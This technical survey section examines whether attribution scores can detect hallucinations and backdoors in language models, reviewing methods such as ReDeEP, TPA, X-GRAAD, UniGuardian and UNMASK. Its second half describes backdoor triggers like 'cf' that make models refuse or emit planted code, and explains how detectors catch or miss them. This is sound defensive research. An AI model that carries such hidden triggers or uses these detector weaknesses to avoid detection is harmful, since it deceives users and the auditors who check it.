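### What the impossibility theorems rule out

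The theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues, discussed earlier, limit what any test can establish for methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. If there are several baselines rather than one, completeness refers to the model's average output over them. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

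The theorems concern questions about how the output changes when one input varies within some distance of its actual value. The paper's two examples are whether raising the input would raise or lower the output, and whether the output responds at all to small changes in the input.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat each question as a hypothesis test. A user who sees only the scores has to decide between two hypotheses, such as "raising the input raises the output" and "raising the input lowers the output".

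- **Specificity** is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, for the least favourable model that satisfies it.
- **Sensitivity** is the probability of correctly rejecting it, for the least favourable model that satisfies the second hypothesis.

Someone who ignores the scores and rejects with probability q has a specificity of 1 − q and a sensitivity of q, which sum to 1. The main theorem implies that no way of using complete and linear scores can guarantee a higher sum.

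It has two conditions. First, the input must be able to vary around its actual value, with some of the baseline lying outside the range in question. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with many different behaviours outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

As the earlier comparison of min(x, 1) with x/2 showed, two functions can share a score and still respond differently to small changes in the input. They can even respond in opposite directions. With a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 3, any complete method gives both x and x(4 − x) a score of 3, but raising the input slightly raises the first function and lowers the second.

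The theorems leave several things possible:

- Plain gradients can answer questions about extremely small changes, and most methods correctly describe a linear model.
- Leave-one-out scores and attention weights are not complete in general, so the theorems say nothing about them.
- Complete and linear scores may be informative for models produced by a particular kind of training, if someone can justify the extra assumptions.
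- Running the model on many altered inputs can answer the question directly.

Specificity and sensitivity refer to the least favourable model, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, in theory for polynomial models and in experiments on eight datasets of tables and images. They did not test language models.

*The Attribution Impossibility* proves a different limit. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models can rely on different ones. No single ranking can then be faithful to each model, stay the same across all of them and still decide which of the two inputs matters more. For example, if two phrases always occur together in the training data, one copy of a model might depend on the first phrase and another copy on the second. A score that passes a test on one copy would then have to rank the phrases differently to be right about the other.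 The researchers checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean.

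## Does weak dependence on the source reveal a hallucination?

The first proposed use of importance scores is to find hallucinations, meaning fluent statements that the source text does not support. The argument has three premises:

1. Statements that the source text supports depend on the source.
2. Statements that it does not support don't depend on it.
3. The importance score captures this dependence.

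If all three hold, a statement with a low score is probably a hallucination.

The simplest score to try is the likelihood gap, which is the leave-one-out score for the whole source, averaged over the tokens of a statement:

gap = (1/n) × Σ [ log p(yₜ | question, source, answer so far) − log p(yₜ | question, answer so far) ]

The sum runs over the n tokens yₜ of the statement. The next table gives invented mean log-probabilities for four statements.

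| Statement | With the source | Without the source | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the source | −0.5 | −2.0 | 1.5 |
| Invented by the model | −1.2 | −1.3 | 0.1 |
| True, stated in the source, and also known from memory | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| False, from a misread passage | −0.6 | −2.4 | 1.8 |

The argument holds for the supported statement and the invented one. Adding the source to the prompt makes a typical token of the supported statement about 4.5 times as likely (e^1.5), but barely changes the probability of a typical token of the invented statement.

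The first premise fails when the model learned the statement in training. The gap is then as small as it is for the invented statement, so a detector would raise a false alarm. The second premise fails when the model misreads the source. Suppose the minutes of a meeting record that a committee rejected the 2019 plan and approved the 2021 plan, and the model writes that the committee approved the 2019 plan. The model could hardly have produced that sentence without the minutes, so the gap is large and the detector misses the error.

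How useful the gap is depends on how common these exceptions are in real text.

### Machine translation

Researchers first tried the idea on translation, which suits it well. A model can't know from memory what an arbitrary German sentence says, so a correct translation has to depend on the source.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, used layer-wise relevance propagation to divide the credit for each predicted word between the source sentence and the translation so far, with the two shares summing to one. The source's share normally fell as the translation went on. When the researchers began the translation with words from an unrelated sentence, the source's share dropped at every later position, even if they inserted only one token. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting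 Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, looked for similar patterns in hallucinations they provoked by altering the source. A detector built on those patterns also worked on natural hallucinations.

*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) used a version of ALTI to measure the source's share in 3,415 German-to-English translations that earlier methods had picked out as suspicious. Human annotators had judged 323 of them to be hallucinations. At detecting translations completely unrelated to the source, the source's share had an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.935 for the translation's log-probability. When the threshold was set to catch 90% of these cases, 67% of the translations flagged by the source's share were correct detections, compared with 31% of those flagged by log-probability.

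For all hallucinations together, the advantage almost disappeared (0.849 against 0.830). Dale and colleagues suggest that averaging over the whole translation hides errors that affect only part of it. A separate model that compared the meanings of the source and the translation did better, at 0.917, without using any information about how the translation model produced the translation.

### Lookback Lens

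Two methods from 2024 applied the idea to general language models. Both are now mainly of historical interest because they were developed on Llama 2, but later detectors still build on them.

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, used only attention weights. For each head and each new token, they computed

lookback ratio = a(source) / [ a(source) + a(answer) ]

where a(source) is the average weight on a source token and a(answer) is the average weight on a token the model has already written. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, which gives 1,024 ratios. They averaged each ratio over a stretch of text and trained a logistic regression to predict whether the stretch was hallucinated.

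The ratio depends on length because it uses averages per token. Suppose a head always puts 40% of its weight on a 500-token source and 60% on the answer. The ratio is 0.03 when the answer has 20 tokens and 0.12 when it has 100, although the head's use of the source hasn't changed.

The data were 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers to questions, all written by Llama-2-7B with the relevant text in its prompt. GPT-4o marked the hallucinated parts, and its judgements agreed with people's in 97% of a sample of 70 summaries. About half of the summaries and a third of the answers contained errors.

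A detector trained on the answers and tested on the summaries had an AUC of 0.85, and the reverse gave 0.82. But in these tests the text was already cut at the boundaries of the hallucinations, which nobody knows in practice. When the detector used a sliding window of eight tokens instead, both AUCs fell to 0.66. A classifier trained on the model's internal vectors did about as well on the pre-cut text but worse with the sliding window, with AUCs of 0.58 to 0.59.

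The trained weights only partly fit the argument. For some heads, more attention to the source counted as evidence of truth (a positive weight), but for others it counted as evidence of hallucination (a negative weight). The detector trained on the answers had an AUC of 0.75 with 100 positive heads, 0.74 with 100 negative heads, and 0.83 with the 100 heads that had the largest weights of either sign. Chuang and colleagues suggest that some heads keep the answer consistent with itself and so should attend to the answer. The negative weights may also be a statistical side effect, because a regression on many correlated heads can use one to correct for another. In either case, the detector learned a pattern over many heads that is more complicated than "little attention to the source means hallucination". *LEMON* (2026), a paper on monitoring new models through their attention maps, still describes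 the ratio as one of its features.

### Source text against parametric knowledge

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that hallucinations arise when a model relies too much on knowledge stored in its parameters and too little on the source. It scores each tendency separately.

The **external context score** of an attention head is the similarity between the current token's last-layer vector and the average last-layer vector of the 10% of source tokens that receive the most attention from that head.

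The **parametric knowledge score** is computed for one feed-forward layer, the part of the network where models are thought to store many facts. It converts the internal list before and after the layer into next-token probabilities P and Q, and measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

ReDeEP adds up the parametric scores from selected layers and subtracts the context scores from selected heads, with weights fitted to labelled examples. A high total suggests a hallucination.

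The group averages fit the theory. Sun and colleagues used RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which people have marked the hallucinated passages. In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had a higher context score on truthful responses than on hallucinated ones, and the later feed-forward layers had higher parametric scores on hallucinated ones. Even when the model already knew the right answer, its context scores were higher and its parametric scores lower than in hallucinations. This suggests that known facts may cause fewer false alarms with these scores than with a likelihood gap.

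However, the scores' names are not quite accurate. The context score measures similarity, so a misreading that uses the same words as the passage could score well. The parametric score measures any change that a feed-forward layer makes to the prediction, including changes based on information that attention has just brought in from the source.

Sun and colleagues also found that truthful responses were less likely when they added noise to the chosen heads, or amplified the chosen feed-forward layers, than when they did the same to other heads and layers. This shows that the chosen components matter for truthful responses, but it is weaker evidence that they caused the hallucinations in RAGTruth, because the researchers didn't try to repair any.

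*InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025; a different Tan from the study of benchmark failures) computed both scores with Qwen3-0.6b, a very small model, on questions about company financial reports. The researchers trained a classifier on its answers, then used the same scores and classifier to check answers written by GPT-4.1 mini. The classifier's F1 score was 75.4%, close to the 76.9% GPT-5 achieved when asked to judge the same answers. The classifier caught more of the hallucinated answers (94% against GPT-5's 66%), but more of its alarms were false (37% against 8%). On Qwen3-0.6b's own answers, GPT-5 had a clearly higher F1 score, at 84.4% against 74.7%.

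Sun and colleagues found that the most informative heads in Llama-2-7B tended to be ones that copy tokens. Tan and colleagues found no such link in Qwen3-0.6b.

### Seven sources of a token's probability

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *TPA* that weighing only the source text against the feed-forward layers leaves out too much. TPA divides the probability of each answer token among seven contributors: the question, the source text, the earlier answer, the current position, the feed-forward layers, the final normalisation step and the starting embedding.

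After each step of the computation, the method converts the internal list into a probability for the chosen token and credits that step with the change in probability. If the probability is 0.01 from the starting embedding, 0.11 after attention, 0.41 after the feed-forward layer and 0.90 after normalisation, the contributions are 0.01, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.49. The contributions always sum to the final probability.

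TPA divides each attention layer's contribution among its heads, then divides each head's share among the tokens according to the attention weights. This division is questionable because a head's share is proportional to the exponential of its effect on the token's logit, which is always positive. If one head raises the logit by 1 and another lowers it by 1, the second still gets 12% of their combined credit. Also, if the question comes first in the prompt, weight on an attention sink at the first token counts as use of the question.

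Lu and colleagues then average each of the seven contributions separately for each part of speech, because relying on feed-forward layers is normal for a word like "the" but suspicious for a name. With 18 parts of speech, this gives 126 features, which they use to train a set of classifiers. Averaging by part of speech improved F1 on RAGTruth by 1.8 to 4.6 percentage points over averaging across all tokens.

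The next table compares the AUCs of TPA and ReDeEP for whole responses. Dolly is a smaller set of summaries, answers and extracted facts.

| Model and dataset | ReDeEP | TPA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, RAGTruth | 0.746 | 0.787 |
| Llama-2-13B, RAGTruth | 0.824 | 0.868 |
| Llama-3-8B, RAGTruth | 0.729 | 0.821 |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 0.795 | 0.713 |
| Llama-2-13B, Dolly | 0.842 | 0.816 |
| Llama-3-8B, Dolly | 0.735 | 0.761 |

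The ReDeEP figures here come from Sun and colleagues' paper. For Dolly, Lu and colleagues list much lower AUCs for ReDeEP, such as 0.514 for Llama-2-7B, but 0.514 is the correlation coefficient in Sun and colleagues' paper. Lu and colleagues seem to have copied the wrong column for most of the older methods, since one of the listed AUCs is negative, which is impossible. With the right figures, TPA does better than ReDeEP on RAGTruth but worse on Dolly for both Llama 2 models.

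TPA also had an AUC of 0.910 on RAGTruth with Mistral-7B and 0.824 with the newer Qwen3-8B, ahead of the two methods compared with it there. But the signals vary between models. A large contribution from the normalisation step to numbers was a strong sign of hallucination in Llama-2-7B but a sign of truth in Llama-2-13B. Neither effect follows from the argument about dependence, and nor does the reversal. TPA therefore needs labelled examples from each new model. It also needs access to the model's internals and takes about 20 seconds per response.

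### Relevance graphs

Relevance-graph detectors work out which parts of the source each part of the answer came from. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, build such a graph as follows:

1. Compute the relevance of every earlier token to each answer token with AttnLRP.
2. Split the source and the answer into short fragments, and keep only content words such as nouns, verbs, names and negations.
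3. Link each answer fragment to the earlier fragments with the highest relevance, whether they are in the source or in the answer itself.
4. Give each answer fragment, together with its linked fragments, to AlignScore, a small model trained to judge whether one text supports another, after further training on this task.
5. Flag the response if the share of unsupported fragments exceeds a threshold.

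Hallucinated fragments tended to draw more of their relevance from the earlier answer and less from the source, as the argument implies. On RAGTruth, the method's F1 score was 76.6% for Llama-2-7B and 81.8% for Llama-2-13B. LRP4RAG, a 2024 method that gives the relevance scores to a classifier or a language model without building a graph, scored 73.5% and 75.9%.

Step 4 makes this a different kind of detector, because AlignScore takes the text itself as input. It could detect that the minutes have "rejected" where the answer has "approved", which relevance scores can't show. But the main comparison doesn't include AlignScore without the graph, so it is unclear how much the relevance scores contribute. The F1 scores are also weak evidence that the method catches hallucinations. When Hu and colleagues varied the threshold for Llama-2-13B, they counted correct responses as the positive class.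 A setting that accepted every correct response had a precision of 72.9%, which gives an F1 of 84.3%. That is higher than the headline result, although more than a quarter of the accepted responses contained hallucinations.

### Measuring the gap sentence by sentence

*Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) tests the argument most directly. Earlier researchers had used likelihood gaps to score whole summaries and answers. Bouke used them to score single sentences and compared the results with those of trained fact-checkers on the same text.

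The basic detector, called the two-pass gap, runs a scoring model over the finished answer once with the source and once without it, then averages the difference in scores over each sentence. Sentences with a small gap are flagged as possible hallucinations. The detector needs no training, only some labelled examples to set the threshold.

A fuller version also splits the source into five chunks and removes each in turn, which takes five more passes. It measures the largest drop in log-probability, the average drop, and the average of the two largest drops, along with Jensen–Shannon divergences between the predictions. A logistic regression combines these features with the gap. The best variant also includes the sentence's length and its perplexity, which is the exponential of its average negative log-probability with the source present.

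Bouke used 600 responses from RAGTruth, 884 meeting summaries from TofuEval, and 598 short answers to questions from RAGBench. The RAGTruth responses had 4,191 sentences, of which 534 contained hallucinations. Bouke kept all sentences about the same source document together in either the training data or the test data, so a classifier couldn't benefit from having seen a test document in training.

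None of the six scoring models had written the answers. Scoring with a different model lets the method check answers from closed commercial models, but the model that wrote a sentence may have depended on the source differently than the scoring model does.

The next table gives sentence-level AUCs, with a 14-billion-parameter scoring model. The judge is a model of the same size that reads the source and assesses whether it supports the sentence. MiniCheck is another trained fact-checker.

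| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-pass gap | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| All features combined | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| ContextCite | 0.736 | 0.699 | 0.668 |
| Entailment model, chunk by chunk | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Model as judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

On RAGTruth, perplexity alone had an AUC of 0.657, so removing the source reveals something that the model's confidence does not. The scoring model's size mattered little. The gap's AUC was 0.717 with the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

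An AUC of 0.745 still means many false alarms. Suppose 127 of 1,000 sentences are hallucinated, about the same share as in this sample, and the scores of hallucinated and other sentences follow normal curves of equal width. A threshold that catches 80% of the hallucinations would flag about 507 sentences, and only 102 of them would be hallucinated. With the judge's AUC, a threshold that catches the same share would flag about 329. In ordinary use, where hallucinations are rarer, an even larger share of the alarms would be false.

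Scoring each sentence separately helped. When Bouke gave every sentence the average gap of its whole answer, the AUC fell to 0.690 on RAGTruth, 0.668 on TofuEval and 0.535 on RAGBench. The lowest gap among an answer's sentences was also better for detecting whether the answer contained any hallucination (0.814 on RAGTruth) than the average gap (0.736). This fits what Dale and colleagues suspected about averaging over whole translations.

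**Computation.** With the smallest scoring model, the two-pass gap takes about 429 billion arithmetic operations per sentence and reaches an AUC of 0.717. The judge needs 20,376 billion, about 47 times as many. The 14-billion-parameter model would need roughly 4,000 billion for its 0.745, if computation grows in proportion to model size. The combined detector needs 17,897 billion, nearly as many as the judge. MiniCheck processes the whole source with 717 billion and reaches 0.831. Anyone who has a suitable fact-checker can therefore get much better results with less than twice the computation of the smallest model's gap. The gap is more attractive for subjects or languages that have no trained fact-checker, although Bouke tested only English.

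**Contradictions.** RAGTruth distinguishes baseless additions from statements that conflict with the source. The combined detector found both about equally well, with AUCs of 0.770 and 0.777. Contradictions that come from misreading the source should be harder to detect, because they should have large gaps. But a contradiction can also come from memory. If a model answers "Berlin" from memory although the source says Munich, removing the source makes "Berlin" more likely, so the gap is negative and the sentence is highly suspect. The AUC for contradictions doesn't show how many of them are of this kind. The combined detector also uses perplexity and length, so the result may not hold for the gap alone. Bouke suggests a signed score as a future refinement, but the two-pass gap already has a sign.

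Adding the gap and the chunk-removal features improved weaker detectors. On RAGTruth, when each detector read the source one chunk at a time, AUC rose from 0.721 to 0.793 for the entailment model, from 0.765 to 0.815 for AlignScore and from 0.792 to 0.832 for MiniCheck. Adding perplexity and length instead helped less. But MiniCheck reaches 0.831 on its own when it reads the whole source at once, and the extra features then don't improve it. They didn't improve the judge either, and on TofuEval they lowered its AUC from 0.881 to 0.851.

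Bouke attributes the poor results on RAGBench mainly to memory. A model can often answer a short factual question without the passage, so even supported answers have small gaps. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because MiniCheck also scored only 0.647, and it checks the answer against the passage instead of measuring how much a model needed the passage. The 1,800-token limit may have hurt all the methods, since it cut off part of RAGBench's long sources in nearly a quarter of cases. The question-and-answer format doesn't seem to be the problem, since the combined detector had an AUC of 0.800 on RAGTruth's questions.

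When a sentence passes the check, the detector can return, as evidence, the chunk whose removal most lowered the sentence's probability. Three annotators judged 120 supported sentences and found that the returned chunk fully supported 58% of them and at least partly supported 82.5%. When a model judged a separate sample, the figure was similar at 88%, compared with 16% for a randomly chosen chunk. The chunks are useful to a human reviewer, but they are not verified citations.

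Repeated facts cause the same errors here as with other removal scores. Removing the source can also make a made-up sentence on the right topic less likely, because the source made the topic likely. *CORTEX* (2026) tries to reduce false alarms on tokens that depend on the source only indirectly. It compares the model's internal states for each token with and without the source, and combines the differences with attention patterns.

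### When memory agrees with the source

If a model states a fact from memory and the source also states it, a hallucination detector should let the statement pass. But someone checking whether the model used the document at all would want to catch that statement. The output can be identical whether the fact came from memory or from the document, so Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, looked for a difference inside the model.

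The researchers used 250 short Wikipedia passages for each of nine models. Half were from before March 2017, so the models had probably seen them in training, and half were from after February 2018 and counted as unseen. The researchers ran each model with and without the passage in its prompt. At each of 10 to 23 layers, they subtracted the internal vector without the passage from the one with it, and reduced the difference to a single number. They then used logistic regression to predict from these numbers whether the passage counted as seen or unseen.

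The AUC was between 0.71 and 0.95, depending on the model. Standard measures of the passage's likelihood under the model reached only 0.55 to 0.60. Comparisons of the model's output with and without the passage, including the KL divergence between its next-token predictions, averaged only 0.58. Yu and colleagues didn't test the likelihood gap itself, but it uses the same kind of information, so it may also perform poorly.

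They caution that their method does not certify where any individual answer came from. A model can still read a passage that it saw in training, and it can recall similar text when given a new one. Having seen the passage in training only makes it possible that the model answered from memory.

It is also uncertain whether the signal reflects memory. The seen and unseen passages differ in date, so the classifier may partly be detecting newer subject matter. Matching the passages by topic changed the results little for the three models tested, but passages on the same topic can still differ in date. On MIMIR, another set of seen and unseen passages, the AUC was between 0.48 and 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Yu and colleagues attribute this to differences in where MIMIR's passages came from, but a signal that mostly reflected dates could also fail on a dataset without the same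 split by date. A better test would force a model to answer from the passage in some cases and from memory in others.

### Factual errors when there is no source

The likelihood gap is undefined without a source text to remove. The tokens of the question can still be scored, but those scores don't indicate whether the answer is true. If one model answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia and another answers "Sydney", both answers probably depend on "capital" and "Australia", and the scores could be nearly identical.

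Importance scores can help explain an error, but someone must first know or suspect that the answer is wrong. If the question contains a false assumption, replacing the words that express it shows whether they led to the answer. Contrasting "Sydney" with "Canberra" can show which words favoured the wrong city. A high score on an irrelevant word may indicate the kind of distraction that Niu and colleagues studied.

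Detectors for answers given without a source usually learn from labelled examples of a model's internal states, and they also have limited accuracy. *RAGognizer* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.938 for its own detector when a source contradicts what the model learned in training. With no source, that detector's AUC was 0.693, and the best detector in the comparison reached 0.723.

A tester can also search for documents after the model has answered and measure the gap against those. But the gap would still be small both for true answers that the model knew from memory and for many false answers. A fact-checker that compares the answer with the documents avoids this problem if the documents are right.

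## Does one dominant token reveal a backdoor?

The second proposed use of importance scores is to find backdoors. If a short trigger almost entirely determines the output, it should score far higher than any token in an ordinary prompt, so a detector would only have to look for a token that dominates the rest.

This doesn't work if ordinary prompts contain dominant tokens too, and many do.

### Harmless tokens that control the output

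A sentiment classifier's answer for the review "The film is not good" depends on "not". The last word of the prompt "Describe the Moon. Answer in French." changes every word of the response. The next table uses invented probabilities to compare these tokens with "cf", a planted trigger that makes a model refuse to answer.

| Token removed | Output explained | Probability with the token | Without it | Fall in log-probability |
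|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" in the review | The label "negative" | 0.97 | 0.04 | 3.19 |
| "French" in the instruction | First word, "La" | 0.90 | 0.001 | 6.80 |
| The trigger "cf" | First word of the refusal | 0.95 | 0.001 | 6.86 |

"French" scores about as high as the trigger, "cf". The meaning of "French" justifies its effect on the output, but nothing about "cf" justifies a refusal. A removal effect can't distinguish the two cases because it measures only how much the output changes. Gradients and attention weights can't distinguish them either.

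*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied a similar pair of cases, using harmless triggers that made models with 1 and 8 billion parameters continue English prompts in French or German. It compared triggered prompts with ordinary translation prompts using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors into many rarely active features. Some features separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly, so the model's internal vectors can differ even when the output language is the same. But this comparison started from known triggers, and the features that detected a trigger did not necessarily control the language switch.

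### Flagging, locating and judging

The term "backdoor detection" covers three tasks:

- **Flagging an input.** Someone has a prompt and wants to know whether it contains a trigger, usually before the model's answer reaches a user.
- **Locating the trigger.** Someone has a triggered prompt and wants to know which tokens set off the behaviour.
- **Judging a model.** Someone has downloaded a model, has no triggered prompt, and wants to know whether it has a backdoor at all.

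Importance scores apply most directly to locating a trigger within a prompt, because some token always has the highest score. But clean prompts also have a highest-scoring token, so locating can't replace flagging the prompts that contain a trigger. Judging whether a model has a backdoor is harder still, because a backdoored model behaves normally on almost every prompt an auditor is likely to try.

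### Early defences for text classifiers

ONION, which Qi and colleagues published in 2021, deletes each word in turn and checks whether the text becomes more fluent. As *MSDT* (2022) gives the formula,

suspicion of a word = perplexity of the full text − perplexity without the word

ONION computes perplexity with GPT-2, not the model under suspicion, as *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) explains. It therefore measures how out of place a word is, regardless of whether the suspect model used it. If "cf" raises a sentence's perplexity from 90 to 380, it scores 290 whether it is a trigger or a typo. *RAP* (2021) found that ONION worked satisfactorily against two attacks with rare-word triggers but failed when the trigger was a natural sentence, which hardly changes the perplexity.

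*Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) introduces AttDef, which measures the suspect model's use of each token with a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. A separate pretrained model, ELECTRA, picks out suspicious texts. The paper reports average success of about 80% against what it calls pre-training attacks and 48% against post-training attacks. AttDef works only when the trigger is a fixed piece of inserted text.

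*A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (2022) found that triggers in backdoored BERT classifiers often draw attention away from other tokens. In one film review, an attention head that normally attended to "brilliant" attended to the trigger, "entirely", instead. The same happened in heads that normally attended to separator tokens or uninformative words. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) reports that removing such heads improved accuracy on texts containing the trigger. This is better evidence than attention weights alone because it shows that these heads contribute to the backdoor.

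### Attention multiplied by gradients

Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, combine attention with gradients in a method called X-GRAAD. Let A(k) be the total attention that token k receives from all positions, averaged over every head and layer, and let G(k) be the gradient norm for the predicted label. The score is

score(k) = ( A(k) − average A ) × ( G(k) / average G )

The average of A is always 1, because the attention weights from each of the n positions sum to 1, giving a total of n shared among n tokens. The first factor is therefore the attention a token receives minus 1. The next table shows the product for some invented tokens.

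| Token | Attention received | Gradient relative to the average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 4.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| "not" in a clean review | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Separator that acts as an attention sink | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary word | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 |

Multiplying by the gradient removes attention sinks, which have little effect on the label. It leaves "not" with a fairly high score.

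A text's anomaly score is the highest score among its tokens. X-GRAAD flags the text if this score exceeds a threshold, which Das and colleagues set at the 95th percentile of the scores on clean texts. It should therefore flag about 5% of clean texts, those with the most dominant harmless tokens. For one model, ALBERT, the threshold is the 65th percentile, so about 35% of clean texts are flagged. Das and colleagues justify the lower figure as close to one standard deviation above the mean, but on a normal curve that point is the 84th percentile, so their threshold is much lower than their rule implies.

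When X-GRAAD flags a text, it misspells the highest-scoring words by inserting or replacing one or two characters, then classifies the text again instead of blocking it. A false alarm therefore usually does little harm, since most reviews keep their label when one word has a typo. This is also why the reported results are attack success and clean accuracy after the repair, not detection rates.

The main tests used the rare words "cf", "mb", "bb", "tq" and "mn" as triggers, with three kinds of attack on film reviews and news articles. On BERT, X-GRAAD cut attack success to zero in all nine combinations of attack and dataset, while ONION left it at 3% to 18%. The zeros look slightly too good, because BERT labels only 91% to 93% of clean SST-2 reviews correctly after X-GRAAD, so a few positive reviews should come out as negative even after a perfect repair. The test probably left out texts that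 the model gets wrong anyway.

The results were weaker for some other models. With DeBERTa on news articles, one attack still succeeded 48.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% under ONION. In the hardest case for ALBERT, 20% of attacks succeeded and clean accuracy was 81.5%, about 11 percentage points below ONION's.

Das and colleagues also tried phrases as triggers. The poisoned classifier depended mostly on one word of each phrase, and X-GRAAD cut attack success from 100% to 5.8% for "a crimson echo" and from 83% to 2.2% for "james bond". This supports the idea that one token dominates in small classifiers, even when the trigger has several words.

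### Output shift when words are hidden

*UniGuardian* (Lin, Lao and colleagues, 2025; a different Lin from BLIP's lead author) applies the idea to generative models:

1. The model writes its response to the full prompt.
2. The detector makes n copies of the prompt and hides m random words in each. By default, a prompt of 50 words gets 100 copies with 3 hidden words each.
3. It runs the model on every copy with the response held fixed and measures how far the logits move:

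   shift(i) = (1/k) × Σ ( σ(logits with copy i) − σ(original logits) )²

The sum runs over the k tokens of the response, and σ maps each logit to a value between 0 and 1.
4. It converts the n shifts into z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations each shift lies above the mean shift. The highest z-score is the prompt's suspicion score.

The last step compares a prompt only with itself, so the size of the shift doesn't affect the score. In the 50-word prompt, about 6 of the 100 copies hide any given word. If hiding that word causes a shift and hiding other words causes none, the z-score of those 6 copies is about 4.0, however large or small the shift is. "French" in a clean prompt could therefore score as high as a trigger. The paper acknowledges that hiding words essential to the task also changes the output of clean prompts.

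The z-score also depends on how many words matter. If a trigger has four words and hiding any one of them disables it, about 23 of the 100 copies cause a shift, and the z-score falls to about 1.9.

The real results don't show such a drop. Lin and colleagues tested Llama models with 8 billion parameters, using a one-word trigger and a four-word trigger that each set off a fixed refusal. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing triggered prompts from clean ones. An adapter is a small set of added weights that developers can train instead of the full model.

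| Trigger and training | Film reviews | Open questions | SMS spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cf", adapter | 0.999 | 0.960 | 0.992 |
| "cf", full model | 0.967 | 0.991 | 0.936 |
| "I watched 3D movies", adapter | 0.997 | 0.960 | 0.968 |
| "I watched 3D movies", full model | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.994 |

One possible explanation is that these models also rely mainly on one word of the phrase, as the classifiers in the X-GRAAD tests did.

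The main results don't include a detection rate at a fixed rate of false alarms, which anyone using the detector in practice would need. If the scores of clean and triggered prompts follow normal curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.936 means catching about 70% of triggered prompts with 5% false alarms, and an AUC of 0.999 means catching nearly all of them. Lin and colleagues counted only triggers that set off the refusal, which is reasonable for a detector of active triggers but makes the task easier.

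A much simpler test did surprisingly well, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.96. It asks the model whether it would allow the prompt and flags the prompt if the answer is anything other than "yes". This may work partly because the trigger still causes a refusal when the prompt is quoted inside the question.

UniGuardian was also tested on mathematics problems, in which many words matter. The prompt included an added rule to refuse any question containing "cf". UniGuardian's AUC was 0.934 with an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.959 with a 70-billion-parameter one. Problems like these may cause few false alarms because their importance is spread over many words. ONION had the same AUC with the smaller model but a lower one (0.832) with the larger model.

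The method takes a lot of computation. For the 50-word prompt, the model has to process 101 sequences for every token of the response. Running them alongside the response cuts the waiting time by more than half, but the total computation stays roughly the same.

### Adding how unrelated a token is to its neighbours

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026; a different Wang from AttnTrace's lead author) presents UNMASK, which adds a second signal to separate triggers from words like "French". It works on masked diffusion models, which start with an answer made entirely of blanks and fill in several at a time, in any order, using the text on both sides. UNMASK uses these models' ability to predict a blank anywhere in the prompt as well.

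For each prompt token, UNMASK computes two quantities:

influence = average of the five largest KL divergences, over the answer's positions, between the predictions with and without the token

independence = m / (m + c)

Here c is the probability the model gives the token when it can see the rest of the prompt, and m is the probability when the whole prompt is blank. If the neighbours make a token more likely, c is larger than m and independence is below one half. The suspicion score is influence times independence. These invented values show the effect:

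| Token | Influence | m | c | Independence | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "French" in "Answer in French" | 6.0 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| "not" in a review | 3.0 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Misspelt word with no effect | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.91 | 0.009 |
| Trigger | 5.0 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.91 | 4.5 |

"French" now scores close to zero because "Answer in" makes the name of a language likely. The last word of a harmless prompt such as "What is a black hole? French." would still score high, since it is both influential and hard to predict.

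A left-to-right model could supply the same information, but it would take the same large amount of computation as the averaging score of Shilpika and colleagues. UNMASK needs only one batch of single-step predictions, with two more inputs than the prompt has tokens.

Wang and colleagues tested UNMASK on 40 backdoored models, made by applying two published attacks to four diffusion models. Each test used 100 triggered and 100 clean prompts. At a 5% false alarm rate, UNMASK detected an average of 99.3% of the triggered prompts, compared with 54.8% for the best of seven older methods. It identified the trigger token in 94% to 100% of cases. It also detected every triggered prompt when the ordinary words "please", "given" and "function" were used as triggers for planted code.

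ONION caught between 12% and 59%. For one of the two attacks, its results were identical for both models tested, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, because ONION runs only GPT-2, not the suspected model.

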